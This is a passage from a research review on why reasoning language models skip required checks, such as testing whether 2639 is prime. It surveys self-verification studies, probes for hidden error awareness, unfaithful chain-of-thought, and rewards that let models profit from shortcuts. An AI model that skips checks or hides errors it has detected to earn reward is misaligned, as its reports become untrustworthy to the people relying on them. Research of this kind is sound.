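Loops that returned to verification were more common in valid traces. When the smaller model wrote code, it went from verifying to planning and back to verifying in 46.6% of valid traces but 19.6% of invalid ones. Alternating between recalling knowledge and redesigning the solution was more common in invalid traces (56.4%) than in valid ones (15.9%).

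The percentages exaggerate the difference in checking, because invalid traces are longer. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 7.5 "verifying, writing code and auxiliary" actions in the smaller model's valid traces and 7.1 in its invalid ones. For R1, the figures are 7.7 and 6.0. The invalid traces are longer mainly because they contain more actions of other kinds. Part of the difference in length may come from how validity is defined, since Yin and colleagues treat unnecessary detours as a flaw.

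In the execution-prediction task, "verification" included following the program's state step by step. Evaluating a guard could therefore get the same label as double-checking an answer, so the study can't show which of the two a bad trace lacked.

A general lack of self-verification is a poor explanation for skipped checks across reasoning models, but it could still explain a skipped check in a particular trace, including the one that stopped at 2639.

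### What do the self-checks find?

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked whether reflection corrects answers or only confirms them. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to mark every point where a trace reached a possible answer, then compared each answer with the next.

More than 90% of the reflections between two answers left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

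These numbers understate how useful reflection is, because it can only help when the first answer is wrong. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points means that reflection corrected at least 17.5% of the wrong answers.

Still, the models don't seem to reflect most where mistakes are most likely. They reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones, and Long and colleagues later saw the same pattern. Kang and colleagues also looked only at what happens after a first answer, and the test of 2639 should have come before that.

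The later study by Long and colleagues covers checks in the middle of a trace. GPT-5 was instructed to classify rechecks as "confirmatory" both when they correctly found nothing wrong and when they missed a real error, and 85–95% of rechecks fell into this category.

One of the paper's examples seems to contain such a miss. A model suggests that triangles ABD and ACB are similar, partly because they share the angle BAD, and then uses a triangle ADC. But the first two triangles share that angle only if D lies on the line AC, in which case A, D and C don't form a triangle. The model starts a recheck and concludes that the triangles are similar after all.

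Long and colleagues suppressed rechecks to find out whether they matter. When a small classifier detected a sentence that begins a recheck, the software inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. In a selective version, the software first looked up the 30 most similar cases among 10,000 past rechecks and intervened only if more than 80% of those 30 had been unnecessary.

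| Model | Accuracy without intervention | All detected rechecks suppressed | Selective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

Suppressing every detected recheck shortened the traces by 11% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Most rechecks were therefore unnecessary, but some caught errors. Selective suppression raised accuracy by about half a point, but these gains may be noise because 42% of the results come from just 60 competition problems, each run 16 times.

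GPT-5 judged about 30% of the collected past rechecks necessary, compared with the 5–15% implied by the earlier count. The figure may be higher because GPT-5 labelled whole episodes instead of single steps.

### Can self-checking find something that isn't there?

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may be unable to fix it, or able to fix it but not trying. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates the two by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, a model let "The answer is 3" stand as its own answer to 1 + 1, but corrected it when the user had written it. Tsui measures the difference like this:

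blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

A model that handles both cases equally well scores 0, and one that never recovers from its own errors scores 1. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 0.645. On school word problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.97, while a related reasoning model scored 0.13 (1 − 0.599 ÷ 0.692). Reasoning models generally had small or negative blind spots, which is a change since the debate of 2023 and 2024.

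But Tsui planted false statements, and a skipped check may not produce any. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from worked solutions and asked four small models whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78% to 99% of these solutions. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a missing step.

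Some of those approvals are defensible, because a reader can often infer the missing step from the rest. But newer models have the same weakness. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models on finding errors in reasoning about images. Omissions were the hardest type of error for all six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and for people too.

Both experiments used reasoning that someone else had altered, so they are indirect evidence about a model rereading its own trace. They suggest a model could reread its work often and carefully without noticing that it had never tested 2639.

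The evidence therefore better supports the idea that models check in the wrong places than the idea that they rarely check. Self-checks aren't concentrated on hard problems, and models are bad at finding omissions. The high rate at which self-checks confirm earlier work is weaker evidence, because a careful model that made few mistakes would also mostly confirm its work.

### Do models look for evidence against their answers?

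Confirming that 5 × 2639 is 13195 can't reveal that the answer 2639 is wrong, but dividing 2639 by 7 could. Models may be more likely to run the first kind of check.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar preference in *Failing to Falsify*, using a rule-discovery game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the hidden rule behind the sequence by proposing other triples. The rule was simply that the numbers increase.

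Suppose a player guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two". Proposing 8, 10, 12 is a compatible test, because the triple fits the guess. Proposing 1, 2, 3 is an incompatible test, and if that triple also follows the rule, the guess is wrong.

The researchers gave models up to 45 turns to guess a rule and propose a triple, in 80 games with varied rules. They tested eleven set-ups, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. All eleven used more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with 0.14 to 0.72 incompatible tests per compatible one. Models with higher ratios tended to find more of the rules.

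Reasoning didn't remove the preference. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games, up from 33%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so it must have improved for some other reason.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried a remedy that psychologists had developed for people. The prompt told the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose one with the opposite property. These are the results with reasoning on:

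| Model | Rules found | Incompatible tests per compatible test | Rules found with the prompt | Ratio with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 0.15 | 36% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 0.19 | 48% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 0.32 | 46% | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 0.75 |

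A second prompt asked for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its opposite. The paper reports that the average rose from 42% to 56%, which matches the average of the two prompts for the six models in the table. Without reasoning, the average was 19%. It rose to 25% with the first prompt and fell to 13% with the second.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on its own output from the first prompt and gave it competition maths problems, with up to five retries after a wrong answer. It eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, up from 33% before the training. For the 32B model, the gain was too small to rule out chance. In this test, the model was told each time its answer was wrong, but a model gets no such signal when it skips a check.

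The game is only a partial match for the 2639 case. A test that fits the guess can also refute it if the true rule is narrower than the guess, but the rules in this study were mostly broad. Still, the game shows that models choose poor tests even when testing is the whole task, which is further evidence of misplaced checking.

### Can models do the test when someone asks for it?

If models assume results that they could have tested, they should often answer correctly when asked directly. GPT-4 rejected most of its own false factorizations in a fresh session, which fits this prediction. But when Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The results may differ because GPT-4 had to judge a single claim about one divisor, while the models Tsui tested had to find the error themselves.

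Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FINEREASON*, asked such pointed questions about puzzles. They took 500 unfinished positions from each of four kinds of puzzle and gave models two separate tasks:

- State checking: can this position still lead to a solution?
- State transition: what is the next move?

In the second task, the prompt included the right answer to the first. A model told it was at a dead end had to go back exactly one step.

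| Puzzle | o1, state checking | o1, next move | GPT-4o, state checking | GPT-4o, next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 81.0% | 70.2% | 52.4% | 38.8% |
| Graph colouring | 94.6% | 65.0% | 56.4% | 49.4% |
| Game of 24 | 97.4% | 86.6% | 82.6% | 23.0% |
| Logic grid | 88.8% | 77.6% | 52.4% | 10.0% |

In the countdown, state checking corresponds to deciding whether 2639 is prime, and choosing the next move corresponds to continuing to 1885. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was good at state checking when asked to do it. GPT-4o was close to guessing, except on the Game of 24, where the player has to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o recognized only 6.4% of the unsolvable Sudoku positions, compared with 73.2% for o1. It nearly always called a position solvable, and seems to have assumed this instead of checking.

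The lower scores for moves don't show that moving is harder than checking, because guessing gets half of the state-checking questions right, while there are many more possible moves. Some errors were also technicalities, such as going back and trying a new digit in the same turn. Even so, the models often failed to go back properly from a position they had been told was a dead end, so a correct check doesn't guarantee the right next step.

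o1 solved none of the Sudoku puzzles when it had to solve them whole. It may not have checked its positions at the right times, or small error rates may have added up over many steps. Chen and colleagues can't tell which, because the state-checking task always specifies what to check.

### Does a usable number discourage checking?

2639 is a convenient result because it divides 13195 and looks like something a program might return. Madiraju found that models question a claim less when it gives them something to calculate with.

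The experiment added an unsupported premise to the question in a word problem. In one version, the premise was that a character called Jones was born in Ohio, and the question asked for the total in dollars. The model replied that the total couldn't be determined because the problem gave no financial information. In the other version, the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3. The same model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

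Four small models pointed out the missing information 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise was usable. The largest model's rate fell from 91% to 79% when the premise was about a person in the problem. These omissions aren't necessarily mistakes, since people normally accept what someone stipulates in a question.

A second experiment avoids that objection. Madiraju either deleted an intermediate value from a partly finished solution or replaced it with a wrong one that the model could have checked against the problem. When the change came late in the solution, the model recovered the right answer 98% of the time after a deletion but only 35% of the time after a replacement. So the model usually worked out a missing value but often didn't rework a wrong one.

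If larger reasoning models behave the same way, an unproven candidate could make them less likely to test it. But this experiment used only one model, with about two billion parameters.

### Do models register errors that they don't state?

A model could also detect a problem without writing it down. Researchers look for this with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity.

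Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning trace would end in a wrong answer. On a model with three billion parameters, the probe rated a random wrong trace as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one 95% of the time. The model itself gave its wrong traces an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5, only slightly below the 4.87 it gave correct ones.

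Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors but hide them, though their results don't quite establish this. The probe already scored 79% after the first step, when the model had often not made the error yet. At that point, the probe may have been detecting how hard the problem was.

To control for difficulty, the researchers compared correct and wrong traces for the same problem. Wrong traces scored clearly higher in three of four ordinary models. They didn't in the one reasoning model tested, but only 14 problems had both kinds of trace. The signal also did little to improve answers. Using the probe to pick the best of 12 traces per problem from the 3B model gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote.

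Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They restarted two small reasoning models from many points in each failed trace and counted how often the new attempts succeeded. In some traces, attempts could still succeed when restarted up to a certain step, but almost never did after it. A trace in which the model accepts 2639 and never returns to it would be a failure of this kind.

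For the 8B model, the probe missed 81% of these failures, meaning it rated the trace at least 50% likely to be correct. It missed 47% of the failures in which a correct answer had remained reachable throughout. Its overall score was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used only features of the text, such as the number of verification sentences. No single probe located the decisive step better than a simple rule based on trace length.

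The models may still have registered something despite these results. A probe that read the same internal activity but was trained differently reversed the pattern, scoring the decisive-step failures as more suspicious. Subhnil and colleagues therefore warn that such comparisons depend on how researchers build the probe.

*The Validation Gap* offers one possible reason why a model might miss an error it is able to catch. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) traced how four small models judge statements such as "5 + 8 = 16". The models relied on components in their middle layers that compare the numbers written in the solution before later layers have finished computing the sum. Copying activity from later layers into earlier ones made the models much better at finding errors.

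A reasoning model can get around this limit by writing out the calculation and then comparing the result. If it doesn't write out the calculation, it may only compare numbers that all agree, as in 5 × 2639 = 13195.

The assumed-result explanation doesn't depend on a hidden error signal, however. A model that treats 2639 as prime without checking would have no internal signal that this is wrong. The explanation is plausible and describes the skipped step better than the other two, but most of the evidence for it comes from small or older models.

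### Counting both kinds of check in the same traces

No published study seems to have counted required checks and self-checks in the same traces. Without such counts, nobody can say whether models that self-check more skip fewer required checks.

The countdown program would be a good place to start. Researchers could measure how often a model skips the program's primality tests on numbers with several composite divisors above the answer. They could separately record each self-check and what it examines. They could also ask the same model in a new session whether each untested number is prime, mixing in some primes so that always answering "no" wouldn't work.

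If the model rarely checks its work, most of the skipped checks would be in traces with few self-checks, but if it checks the wrong things, they would also appear in traces with many self-checks. If the model then correctly called the untested numbers composite, it was able to do the test but had assumed the result.

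## Why would a model skip a check it can perform?

Nobody has established why Claude 4 Sonnet didn't test 2639, but experiments support three general causes. A model can follow a familiar pattern instead of the program it was given, learn to ignore written steps because those in its training text were unreliable, or check itself less because it was rewarded for short traces. A fourth proposed cause, that rewarding only final answers doesn't penalize skipped checks, applies only to some questions. None of the experiments counted skipped required checks, so all four causes are conjectures when applied to 2639.

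The depth limit of a single pass doesn't apply to a model that writes out its steps, but a preference for confirming tests could add to any of the four.

### Familiar patterns

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether models follow a program's rules when those rules conflict with what the symbols usually mean. They wrote out complete rules for a small version of the programming language C. They gave models the rules and a program, and asked for the final values of its variables. Then they changed the rules in two ways:

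- In the swapped version, `+` means subtract, `-` means add, `<` means "greater than", `==` means "not equal", and so on.
- In the new-symbol version, characters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords but keep the usual meanings.

Under the swapped rules, the guard `n % d == 0` is true when `d` does not divide `n`. These are the accuracies on 162 short programs that people had adapted from coding problems:

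| Model | Usual rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

For four of the five models, the new symbols hurt performance much less than the swapped ones, which suggests that the models didn't fail only because the rules were unusual. Most models could also match individual rules to their descriptions almost perfectly in a multiple-choice test, so they could read the notation. The most likely explanation is that the models kept reading `+` as addition.

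Gemini 2.5 Pro is the main exception, losing only three points. On long, machine-generated programs, however, its accuracy fell from 69% to 26% with swapped meanings and to 49% with new symbols. The results also depend on how the rules are written. In a second, more detailed notation, QwQ fell from 98% to 7%, while o3-mini fell only to 63%.

A more basic problem is that a model that reads `==` as "equals" still evaluates the guard, but gets the wrong result. Thimmaiah and colleagues therefore show that habit can override explicit instructions, but not that habit makes models skip checks.

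For 13195, the habit might be to assume that the first divisor found is prime. Most code in a model's training data that looks for prime factors probably counts up from 2, which makes the assumption correct. A model with this habit would make mistakes only when counting down. Another possible habit is reusing the loop from HumanEval problem 24, which doesn't check whether the divisor is prime.

A small change to the program could separate the two explanations. Suppose the countdown had to return the first divisor whose digits add up to an odd number. The digits of 2639 add up to 20 and those of 1885 to 22, so the right answer would be 1015, whose digits add up to 7. If a model still stopped at 2639, a habit about primes would not explain it. The pattern from problem 24, or a general tendency to drop the second half of a guard, would be a better explanation.

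### Training text that makes skipping pay

A model could also learn from its training text that written steps are less reliable than the question. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, created this situation on purpose. They trained small networks from scratch on two million lines of arithmetic like this one:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

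The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. Each line has a question, one intermediate step and an answer.

The researchers then corrupted some of the lines. In one experiment, they put a random number in place of a number in the question in 1% of lines, and in place of the 18 in the intermediate step in 10% of lines, but left the answers unchanged. A corrupted line might read "2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 → 96". A network that computes its answer from the written step would predict 21, and training would count that as an error.

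The network is right about 90% of the time if it calculates the answer from the step it has just written, and about 99% of the time if it ignores that step and calculates the answer directly from the question. It learned the first strategy before the second. In between, it gave nearly random answers whenever the question and the step disagreed.

With clean training data, the network kept using the step, although it could have performed equally well without it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple rules, because one subtraction is easier to learn than a multiplication followed by a subtraction. When they made the question harder relative to the step, it took more noise to make the network skip the step. More training generally made skipping more likely.

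They also looked at shortcuts, using arithmetic modulo 38 and questions of the form (a − b) × c. For (30 − 4) × 19, the proper route is to write 26 × 19 = 494, which is 13 × 38, so the answer is 0. But 19 times any even number is a multiple of 38, so anyone who notices that 30 and 4 are both even can answer 0 without calculating 30 − 4.

The paper treats c = 0, c = 2 and c = 19 as shortcuts because the answer is then likely to be 0. The answer is always 0 when c = 0, and it is 0 half the time when c = 19. When c = 2, it is 0 only if a − b is 0 or 19, which happens about 5% of the time.

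According to the paper's charts, networks skipped more on these inputs by two measures: changing the written step had less effect on the answer, and wrong steps more often came with right answers. But part of that rise comes from the arithmetic. When c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, so even a network that never skipped would seem to ignore the step. If the three values of c on these inputs are equally common, such a network would keep its answer after about 52% of random changes to the step, compared with about 8% across all values of c. The paper's text also describes a third measure as lower on the shortcut inputs, which would mean less skipping by the paper's definition.

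The noise experiment is therefore the stronger evidence. It shows that learning to imitate text can lead a model to skip a step when skipping helps it match the text, at least in a three-layer network trained only on arithmetic. The analogy with 2639 is loose, because the network still writes the step and then ignores it, whereas a skipped check never appears in the trace. A model could also learn to leave out routine checks because human-written solutions often do, but this experiment didn't test that.

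### Rewards for the final answer

Suppose a model has two ways of answering questions about largest prime factors. A careful trace tests the candidate, takes 400 tokens and is always right. A hasty trace skips the test, takes 250 tokens and is right on 90% of the questions. If the reward depends only on the answer, the careful trace gets an average reward of 1.0 and the hasty one 0.9.

Checking still earns more reward, but the whole difference comes from the one question in ten that is like 13195, where only the careful trace earns the full reward. Both traces earn it on questions like 15.

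This matters because of how developers train reasoning models. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, a model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If half the answers in a group are careful and half are hasty, the careful ones get an advantage of +1 on 13195 and the hasty ones get −1. On 15, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and training favors neither kind.

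Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such training favours sound reasoning even though nobody grades the steps. Their main assumption is that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after unsound reasoning, p the share of sound traces and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group, the average advantages are:

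- sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ
- unsound traces: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

Whenever α is greater than β, sound traces have a positive advantage and become more common.

The question about 13195 meets this assumption, because α is 1 and β is 0 for the two kinds of trace above, but the question about 15 doesn't, because both are 1. The theorem is therefore compatible with the worry that skipped checks go unpunished. Training on answers discourages skipping a check where skipping changes the answer, so training questions with few such cases would discourage it very little. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that training could reinforce a mistaken belief that happens to produce right answers.

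To test the argument, they needed to measure sound reasoning. The usual metric, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gets the right answer. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. With G attempts, of which D have both a right answer and correct reasoning, it is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) ÷ C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. If a model gets six of ten attempts right but reasons correctly in only three of those, its Pass@2 is 87% and its CoT-Pass@2 is 53%.

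The researchers compared the model Qwen2.5-32B before and after training on answers. On two sets of AIME competition problems, the untrained model caught up with the trained one in Pass@K given enough attempts, but it stayed behind in CoT-Pass@K even with 1,024 attempts. The untrained model had apparently been getting some right answers through bad reasoning. In one problem about a rhombus, it wrote that the diagonals "are perpendicular and bisect each other, so ABCD is a square". That doesn't follow, because a square's diagonals must also be equal, but the model still reached the right answer, 480.

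The result fits the comparison by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which reasoning models took fewer shortcuts than their ordinary counterparts. But the result didn't hold everywhere. The gap was smaller on easier problem sets, and a 7B model already trained on a reasoning model's traces showed no clear gain on maths when it had many attempts.

Training on answers also left a lot of bad reasoning in place. After 400 training steps, the model answered most of the fully learned training questions correctly nearly every time, but for the median question, the grader accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the right answers. Once every answer in a group is right, the rewards are equal, and GRPO can't remove the remaining flaws. This is consistent with the calculation for 15.

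All of these figures depend on a grader model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Its instructions listed omissions as a type of error, and the researchers ran it three times on each trace and read many of its verdicts themselves. Repeated runs reduce random mistakes but not consistent ones. If the grader tends to fill in a missing test without flagging the omission, as one small model did for Naik and colleagues, it may do so all three times, and the true share of sound traces could be lower than 70%.

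### Pressure for short traces

Long traces are expensive, so developers often add a reward for brevity. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 survey, describes length penalties as a primary strategy for making reasoning more efficient. Such a penalty can reverse the result of the earlier calculation:

| Reward | Careful trace (400 tokens) | Hasty trace (250 tokens) |
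|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Minus 0.05 per 100 tokens | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Minus 0.10 per 100 tokens | 0.60 | 0.65 |

With GRPO, even a tiny length penalty could be enough to favor skipping the check. On the nine questions in ten where both traces are right, their rewards differ only because of the penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the hasty traces get an advantage of +1 and the careful ones −1, however small the penalty is. On the tenth question the signs reverse, so the hasty traces average an advantage of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Real traces vary in length for many other reasons, which would weaken this effect.

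Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, measured what a length reward did to a 7B reasoning model. They used a formula from Kimi K1.5, a reasoning model made by Moonshot AI, which gives the shortest right answer in each group the largest bonus. To track self-checking, they counted the tokens between words such as "wait", "check" and "but", so a higher number means less frequent reflection. The tests run from easiest to hardest:

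| Test | Length of new traces, relative to old | Tokens between reflective words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31% | 105 → 814 | 91.7% → 86.0% |
| MATH500 | 56% | 108 → 128 | 92.0% → 88.4% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 56% | 91 → 115 | 81.8% → 72.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 66% | 103 → 120 | 88.1% → 87.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 77% | 85 → 99 | 48.3% → 50.0% |

On the school word problems in GSM8K, reflection nearly disappeared. Judging by the averages, it fell from about 13 reflective words per trace to about one for every two traces. On the hardest problems the model kept most of its reflection, presumably because it couldn't get the reward for a right answer without it. Finding the largest prime factor of 13195 is closer in difficulty to the easy problems, so a model trained this way might well drop the test.

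The loss of reflection may not have caused the loss of accuracy, because the traces also lost other material. When Deng and colleagues penalized traces with very few reflective words and stopped giving wrong answers a bonus for brevity, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 92.7%. But the traces were also about twice as long as under the original length reward, so either the reflection or the extra length could explain the improvement.

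Other experiments found less damage. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models no reward for an answer that came after a token limit, and lowered the limit in stages. A 1.5B model's average trace shrank from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while its accuracy went from 56.8% to 57.4%. The larger QwQ-32B's traces shrank by about half, and its accuracy fell by 3.2 points.

In the small model, phrases that signal hesitation became much rarer per 1,000 tokens, and phrases that signal self-verification became slightly rarer. Its traces on that test were about a third as long as before, so the number of verification phrases per trace must have fallen by roughly two thirds. Accuracy held up, so most of the dropped checks were probably unnecessary. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) similarly found that backtracking declined under length rewards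 while verification kept a stable share of the reasoning, though a stable share of a shorter trace can still mean fewer checks.

Some reflection may be a sign that the reasoning is going wrong. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that wrong answers often contain too much reflection, with the model repeating itself. However, *ChainPrune* (2026) found that two length-reduction methods, DAST and the one from Kimi K1.5, noticeably lowered accuracy. Deng and colleagues found no average loss of accuracy for DAST when they tested its published model with a 16,000-token limit, so the training details seem to matter.

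Researchers have also removed checks from traces, with conflicting results. In *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (2025), pruning the verification steps raised a 7B model's average accuracy from 57.0% to 63.0%. Kang and colleagues found that training on traces with more reflections made models more accurate, even when the total amount of training text stayed the same. In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), accuracy fell from 98.95% with full traces to 93.70% when the method removed reflections it classified as redundant. Cutting traces to the same length without selecting what to remove gave 73.60%. The method evidently kept most of the useful material, but some of the reflections it removed were probably useful too.

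A penalty on redundant tokens can discourage a required check, depending on what it counts as redundant. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalizes only the tokens after the first correct answer, so that a model can still correct its mistakes without penalty. This works well for 13195, because the test that rejects 2639 comes before the trace reaches 29. For 15, the correct answer, 5, first appears as an untested candidate. If the penalty starts there, it covers the test of whether 5 is prime, and the model gets a higher reward by leaving that test out.

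## What makes models carry out the check?

The most reliable way to get a check done is to take the choice away from the model, either by running the program or by requiring a proof that software verifies. Prompts and training can make models check more, but models can still skip tests. No study seems to have measured how many skipped checks any remedy prevents, and most of the evidence concerns accuracy in general.

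| Remedy | What forces the check | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the program | The computer evaluates every guard it reaches | A working environment for the code | One run covers one input |
| A required written format | The prompt has a blank for each piece of evidence | Two to three times as many steps | The model fills a blank with a guess |
| Writing out every state | Each executed line gets its own entry | Very long traces | The model writes a wrong entry or runs out of space |
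| Rewarding correct steps | Nothing at the time of use, only habit | Training data with known intermediate values | The rewards don't cover the step that matters |
| Formal proof | The proof checker rejects an unproved conclusion | Invariants, proofs and a specification | The specification omits a property |
| Comparison with known results | A person insists on it | Human time | The known cases don't expose the error |

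### Running the code

Abdollahi and colleagues tried a limited form of the first remedy on 439 of the computation errors in their collection. For each error, they wrote and ran a short piece of Python for the calculation the model had got wrong. They then gave the model the result, along with the correct part of its earlier reasoning, and asked it to finish again. The number of wrong answers fell by nearly 59%, to 181.

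People did the hardest part of this work by locating each error and deciding what to calculate. The equivalent help for 2639 would be to run `is_prime(2639)` and give the model the result, `False`. But anyone who knows to run that test has already noticed that the model skipped it. The researchers didn't try the method on the category that includes the 2639 case, or report how many answers a second attempt without this help would have corrected.

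In the remaining 181 cases, some models failed to use the number they received. Others had also mishandled a loop or branch, or made a new mistake while revising.

A coding agent doesn't need to find the error if it can run the whole program. A computer evaluates every guard in the countdown on 13195 in a fraction of a second, which shows what the program returns on that input.

A claim about all inputs is different. Someone who claims that the countdown works without `is_prime` might test it on 15, 21, 22 and 26. The countdown would pass all four tests, because each number is a product of two primes.

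Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, describes a case from work with Anthropic's Claude on Chomp, a game in which players take bites from a chocolate bar and whoever takes the poisoned corner square loses. Suppose the bar has three rows of b squares and q rows of one square. For every b from 2 to 6, the player to move is in a losing position when q = 2b − 3. For b = 7 that formula gives 11, but the true value is 12, so this one case refutes the general formula even though it held in the five cases before.

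### Making the model write down its evidence

Running the code isn't always practical, for example when a large project needs software that isn't installed. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 pairs of proposed fixes for the same bug and asked whether both would pass and fail the same tests. The model could read the project but not run it. One prompt let it reason freely, and another gave it a template to fill in with what each fix changes, what each test would do, and which path through the code leads to that result.

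In one pair, both fixes were supposed to write a year as two digits. When the model reasoned freely, it skipped a required check on which function the code would call and assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the project had its own `format`, which takes a date and crashes when given a plain number.

On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but it also raised the average number of steps from 10 to 28. The study did not compare the template with a free-form version of the same length, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps.

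Ugare and Chandra's own error analysis shows that a model using the template can still skip cases, although they argue that the template prevents this. In about half of the 19 remaining mistakes, the model missed a difference between the fixes, typically because it hadn't traced every relevant path or had overlooked part of a test. In a separate set of questions about code, the model carefully traced five functions, missed later code that already handled the problem, and gave a confident wrong answer. The template barely improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on those questions, from 84.2% to 84.8%.

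A template for the countdown could include the line "Is the returned number prime? Evidence:". A model could still write only "yes", but a reader would see at once that the evidence was missing.

### Writing out every state

A code world model is a language model trained on records of running programs. Each entry in a record contains a line of code and the values of the program's variables when that line runs. To predict a program's output, the model writes its own record, entry by entry. *CWM* (2025) reports that a model of this kind achieved its best score on CRUXEval output prediction, 87.3%, by writing full records.

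In this format, the model has to write out entries for the call `is_prime(2639)`, testing `d` = 2, 3, 4 and so on until it reaches 7. If it went straight to `return i`, those entries would be visibly missing.

The drawback is length. The countdown rejects 10,555 numbers before it reaches 2639, so even at two entries per number it would need more than 21,000. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) gave a model of this kind about 8,000 tokens per program. The version that divides out each factor would fit much more easily, because it needs only about 50 entries to reach 29.

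The model was right on 85.0% of CRUXEval programs and 91.4% of HumanEval cases. It ran out of space on 0.8% of the CRUXEval programs and 4.1% of the HumanEval cases. Strings made up 46% of CRUXEval outputs but 73% of the remaining errors there, probably because of how the model splits text into tokens. For example, "-." is one token on its own but is split up inside "a-.-.b", which makes the separator hard for the model to find, so a record can include every step and still contain wrong values.

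Rahmani also tested the model on long lists of commands that rearrange the values of five variables. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands, mainly because the model wrote down a command that wasn't the next one in the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct commands, the model still tracked the variables with 90% accuracy after 128 steps. These programs had no branches, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a model misjudges a guard.

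Making more of the calculation visible helped somewhat. Rahmani rewrote failed programs to put hidden intermediate values on their own lines, and the CRUXEval score rose to 90.4%. This comparison favors the rewrites because Rahmani changed only the failures, so the score couldn't fall.

### Rewarding correct steps

Rewarding a model for its final answer doesn't discourage it from skipping a check when the answer is right anyway. Two research teams therefore also rewarded models for predicting what happens partway through a program's run, and used Python to get the correct values.

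Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, turned real runs into questions about which statement comes next and what value or type a variable has. They sampled up to ten questions per program. With their settings, the reward for predicting an output was

reward = 1 if the final answer is right (otherwise 0) + the share of questions answered correctly.

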